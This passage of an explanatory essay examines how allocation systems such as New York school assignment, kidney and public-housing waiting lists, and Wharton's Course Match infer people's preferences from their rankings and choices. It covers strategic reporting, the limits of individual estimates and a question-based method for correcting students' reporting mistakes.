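| Asian | 49% | 11.9 |
| Hispanic | 32% | 10.2 |
| Black | 28% | 9.0 |
| Richest quarter of neighbourhoods | 51% | 12.0 |
| Poorest quarter of neighbourhoods | 21% | 8.8 |

Much of the racial difference comes from Staten Island, which has a large white population and where officials had placed 88% of students. Students with low maths scores gained more than those with high scores (10.6 miles against 8.9).

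Comparing these gains involves an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that a mile of travel is equally bad for everyone. If students from the poorest neighbourhoods minded each mile 36% more than those from the richest, perhaps because their journeys were slower, the two groups would have gained equally. We cannot tell from the lists whether the poorer students did mind each mile more.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues checked the model against several outcomes. At students' first-choice schools, an average of 16.7% of pupils had high maths scores, and the model predicted 18.4%. At their twelfth choices, the average was 10.4% and the prediction was 11.8%. The model predicted distances less well, but it roughly reproduced how similar students' first, second and third choices were, including in lists from the following year. About 93% of students who got a place in the main round enrolled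 at that school. The students with the largest estimated gains, those whom officials would probably have placed under the old system, also had the largest improvements in test scores and graduation rates. These checks don't measure any student's utility directly, but they make it unlikely that the estimates are badly wrong on average.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much a school system could gain from knowing exact utilities. Sending students to the nearest school with space would be worse than the assignment with the highest total utility by the equivalent of 19 miles per student. The new system, which uses only rankings, achieves 80% of this gain. Another assignment based on rankings, which can override some admission priorities, would achieve about 84%. Exact utilities could therefore add at most 16% of the gain, and part of that would come from ignoring the schools' admission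 rules.

### When people's choices affect what they get

New York's old system gave students good reason to rank programmes strategically, because programmes could see how each applicant had ranked them, and some considered only applicants who had ranked them first.

Suppose the city adopts a similar rule and considers applicants only for the option they list first. An applicant values the apprenticeship at 1 and the course at 0.6. She has a 30% chance of getting the apprenticeship if she lists it first, and she is certain to get the course if she lists that first. Listing the apprenticeship has an expected utility of 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so she lists the course. If the city took her list at face value, it would wrongly conclude that she prefers the course. If it knew her chances, it could correctly infer that v is at least 0.3, a much weaker conclusion than a ranking normally allows.

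Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues did not know how strategic New York's students had been, so they calculated the benefit of the new system under two extreme assumptions. The first was that students had listed their true favourites, and the second was that each student had submitted the best possible list given her chances at every programme. There were more than 85 trillion possible lists, too many to check, so they limited each simulated student to her 10, 15 or 20 favourite programmes. With ten programmes to choose from, only 12% of students would do best by submitting their true ranking. Yet the estimated benefit of the new system fell only from 10.6 miles under the first assumption to about 8.5 under the second.

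The assumption about strategy therefore matters far more for inferring one student's preferences from her list than for comparing the two systems. A city that used the old lists to judge whether a particular student envied her neighbour could easily get even her ranking wrong.

Students can still have reasons to rank strategically under deferred acceptance. One student in five ranked the maximum of 12 programmes and may have left out popular ones to make room for safer choices. The researchers excluded the top 2% of students, who were guaranteed places at certain schools only if they ranked those schools first. When the researchers dropped everyone with a full list, or ignored each student's last choice, the new system still achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain.

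But students can safely be honest only because the algorithm uses their rankings and nothing else. Suppose the city collected honest rankings, used them to estimate everyone's v, and then started maximising the sum of estimated utilities. Since that rule gives courses to the people who seem to value them most, applicants would have a reason to rank courses lower than they honestly would. The estimates might therefore be accurate for the year in which the city collected the rankings but become misleading once it used them to allocate courses.

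### Waiting lists for kidneys and housing

People on a waiting list face a different strategic problem, which is whether to accept what is available or wait for something better. In the United States, a patient who needs a kidney from a deceased donor can turn down an offer and stay on the list. *Equilibrium Allocations Under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021) uses records of these decisions from the New York City area. It models each decision as an optimal stopping problem, in which the patient accepts a kidney if it is worth at least as much to her as continuing to wait.

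A refusal therefore shows that the patient values the kidney less than continuing to wait, and the value of waiting depends on the rules of the list. The applicant in the earlier example, who could apply for an apprenticeship every month, faced the same kind of choice. Continuing to apply was worth 0.64 when each application had a 20% chance of success, but only 0.31 when the chance was 5%. If waiting were worth the same amounts to a patient who valued a kidney at 0.5, she would refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second, although her preferences had not changed.

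Reform planners can easily overlook this. *Dynamic Incentives in Wait List Mechanisms* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the simulations that guided a 2014 redesign of the American kidney list held patients' decision rules fixed. Such a simulation would have the patient refuse the kidney in both cases.

Agarwal and colleagues used their model of how patients respond to find that past reforms had mostly redistributed kidneys between patients, leaving overall welfare and the number of discarded kidneys about the same as under first come, first served. All patients wanted some types of kidney, but they differed a lot in how much they valued others. The researchers designed a system that uses these differences and would benefit patients as much as an 18.2% increase in the number of donors. According to NYU's *Spotlight* on one of the researchers, Daniel Waldinger, the system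 could lead to hundreds more transplants a year in New York alone and make most types of patients better off. A large average benefit can still leave some types of patients worse off.

Doctors and officials may care about more than patients' preferences. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, evaluate kidney allocation by how many years of life transplants add. They point out that a system designed around choice may not do well by this measure. For example, a patient who is tired of dialysis might reasonably accept a kidney that a doctor trying to maximise her survival would turn down.

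Choices on a housing list reflect both how much people like a flat and how badly they need one. Suppose a household values one flat at 1 and another at 0.7, but would have to wait five years for the first. If it discounts a flat's value by 10% for each year of delay, the first is worth only 0.59 to it today, so it applies for the second. An analyst who ignored the waiting times would wrongly conclude that the household likes the second flat more.

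In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design*, Waldinger (2021) estimated applicants' preferences from the public housing waiting list in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where flats differ and applicants must wait as well as pay for them. He found that giving applicants more choice creates an economically important trade-off between efficiency and redistribution.

For example, two households might have opposite preferences between two developments, each valuing flats in its favourite at 0.9 and flats in the other at 0.1. The first household is homeless, which counts as 0, and the second has a home it values at 0.6. If they can choose a development, both apply and would get flats in their favourites. If the housing authority instead offers a flat in a random development, the offer has an expected utility of 0.5. That is less than the second household's current home is worth to it, so it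 stays there and the first household has a shorter wait. But the first household now has an even chance of a flat it values at only 0.1.

Estimated preferences can show how large this trade-off is, but not how to resolve it. In Waldinger's 2019 version of the paper, the best system depends on how strongly society wants to redistribute to the worst-off, although many cities use systems that would be a poor choice for Cambridge.

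Arnosti and Shi (2020), in *Design of Lotteries and Wait-Lists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, reach a related conclusion from theory. They compare separate lotteries for each flat with a waiting list on which people lose their priority if they refuse an offer. Both lead to the same outcomes and push people to accept flats that barely suit them. A single lottery number for all flats improves the match, because someone with a good number can be selective. But when many applicants have little need, improving the match means doing less for the neediest. In their earlier version, Arnosti and Shi (2017) show that good matching may produce the highest total utility if few people have extremely bad alternatives, and that targeting need may do so if more people have them.

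These studies give the city reason to be cautious about treating acceptance as a sign of contentment. An applicant who is unable to wait may accept a course immediately even though she values it less than someone who turns it down does.

### Reporting mistakes in course allocation

Business schools including Wharton and Columbia use Course Match to allocate course seats. In the original version, each student gives every course a value from 0 to 100. She can also adjust the value of any pair of courses, for example if two cover the same material. The system gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, finds prices at which demand roughly matches the available seats, and buys each student the best schedule she can afford. Students have little reason to envy each other because they have similar budgets and face the same prices, but this depends on their reports accurately reflecting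 their preferences.

Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested the system in a laboratory experiment before Wharton adopted it. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. Students gave values to only about half of the 25 courses. They adjusted the values of an average of 1.08 of the 300 possible course pairs, and at least half of the students adjusted none. When students compared their schedule with others, 16% of their answers contradicted the values they had reported. In these cases, the reported values of the two schedules differed by a median of 13%.

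Budish and Kessler still concluded that students reported their preferences "accurately enough to realize the efficiency and fairness benefits". Of the students, 42% preferred their schedule from Course Match, 32% preferred the one from the type of auction Wharton used before, and the rest had no preference. This is a reasonable case for adopting Course Match, but it also shows that a new system can be better on average while nearly a third of people prefer what the old one gave them.

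Soumalias and colleagues propose correcting the mistakes by asking students a few questions of the form "Do you prefer schedule A or B?" They train a separate neural network on each student's reported values and update it after every answer. They then use the network to find the best schedule for her at the final prices. In their small example, a student with a budget of 1 can take two of four courses. Courses 1 and 2 cost 0.6 each, and courses 3 and 4 cost 0.3 each. For simplicity, the example uses a linear model instead of a neural network.

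| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The first question compares the two pairs that look best according to her reports, courses 2 and 4 against courses 1 and 4. She prefers 1 and 4, so the model raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers its estimate for course 2. After another question, it picks the right pair, although three of its four estimates are still wrong. The system needs to find the best affordable schedule, which can require less accuracy than finding the value of each course.

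To choose questions, the system keeps a list of schedules ranked by the student's preferences. It finds the most promising affordable schedule not yet on the list and asks her to compare it with the schedule in the middle of the list. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, as in a binary search. Twenty-five questions are always enough to rank at least ten schedules, which settles 45 pairwise comparisons.

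Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on simulated students whose mistakes matched those in the laboratory experiment. The table shows utilities as a percentage of the average utility Course Match would achieve if it had everyone's full preferences.

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Students pick schedules in a random order | 76.5% | 30.3% |
| Course Match | 79.3% | 41.5% |
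| With 10 random questions | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| With 10 chosen questions | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| With 20 chosen questions | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Course Match if students made no reporting mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |

Correcting mistakes with ten chosen questions raised average utility by 8.3 percentage points, while using Course Match instead of letting students pick in a random order raised it by only 2.8. In New York, the choice of system mattered a lot because the old one left so many students without an offer. Once a reasonable system is in place, learning more about preferences may help more than improving the algorithm.

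These gains may be smaller in practice. The main simulations assume that students answer every comparison correctly, although the method still did well when students got many wrong. Soumalias and colleagues left testing with real students for future work. They also gave all the simulated students the same tendency to make mistakes, so we cannot tell from the results whether some groups would need more questions than others.

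### Asking and watching

The course experiments confirm that people are bad at reporting their preferences as numbers, but they also show that the results depend heavily on which comparisons the system uses. Ten random comparisons between affordable schedules raised average utility by just 0.6 percentage points, because the model could already predict most of the answers. An applicant's past choices are more like these random comparisons than like comparisons selected by the system.

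New York's lists combine some of the strengths of asking and watching. Students state their preferences, and their answers affect where they are placed. Officials can also see whether students take up their places, as 93% did in the main round. The city could do something similar by asking applicants to rank the options, using the rankings in a way that rewards honesty, and checking later who drops out. It would still need to ask a few questions about lotteries to find v.

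### Comparing systems and deciding for individuals

The New York study can be informative about the whole system even though its estimate for each student is uncertain. The part of a student's taste for a programme that her recorded characteristics do not explain, ε_ij, has a standard deviation of 7.9 miles. Her list narrows this down, but Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cannot observe her actual utility, so they use its expected value. If the errors for all 69,907 students were independent and had a standard deviation of 7.9 miles, the error in the average would typically be only 0.03 miles.

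In general, if individual estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, and all share a common error b, the typical error in the average of n estimates is

√(b² + s²/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. For a single person, n is 1, so nothing cancels.

Suppose 1,000 applicants all have v = 0.5, but the city's estimates are equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The city has enough places to give everyone either a course or a 60% chance of an apprenticeship. The errors mostly cancel in the average estimate, which will almost certainly be within 0.02 of the truth, so the city will correctly conclude that the lottery is better by about 0.1 on average. If it instead uses each applicant's own estimate to choose for her, the errors don't cancel, and about 500 applicants will get the course and lose 0.1 each.

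An error shared by all the estimates would distort the comparison too. If the city also overestimated everyone's v by 0.15, the average estimate would be about 0.65, and the city would wrongly choose courses for everyone. Strategic behaviour can cause such errors, because the same rules give many people the same reason to misstate what they want. If the estimates for one group shared an error, comparisons between groups would be distorted however many people the city observed.

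Checking for envy-freeness requires accurate estimates of each person's preferences, even when the city checks thousands of people at once, because a false alarm for one applicant does not make up for undetected envy in another. The course simulations show that a method can help students on average and still leave some worse off. When only one student answered ten questions, her utility rose by 14.5% on average. But 10.4% of students would have preferred their schedule without the questions, and their loss averaged 8.9%. After 20 questions, 8% were still worse off. A university could reasonably adopt the method for its average gain, but it could not promise any particular student that her preferences would be better understood.

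A system can improve its estimate of one person's preferences by borrowing information from other people, as a prior does. Soumalias and colleagues considered training one model on all the students together but decided against it for strategic reasons. A student could change how the system represented other people's preferences by changing her own answers. Students would also have a reason to answer as late as possible, to benefit from a model already improved by everyone else's answers.
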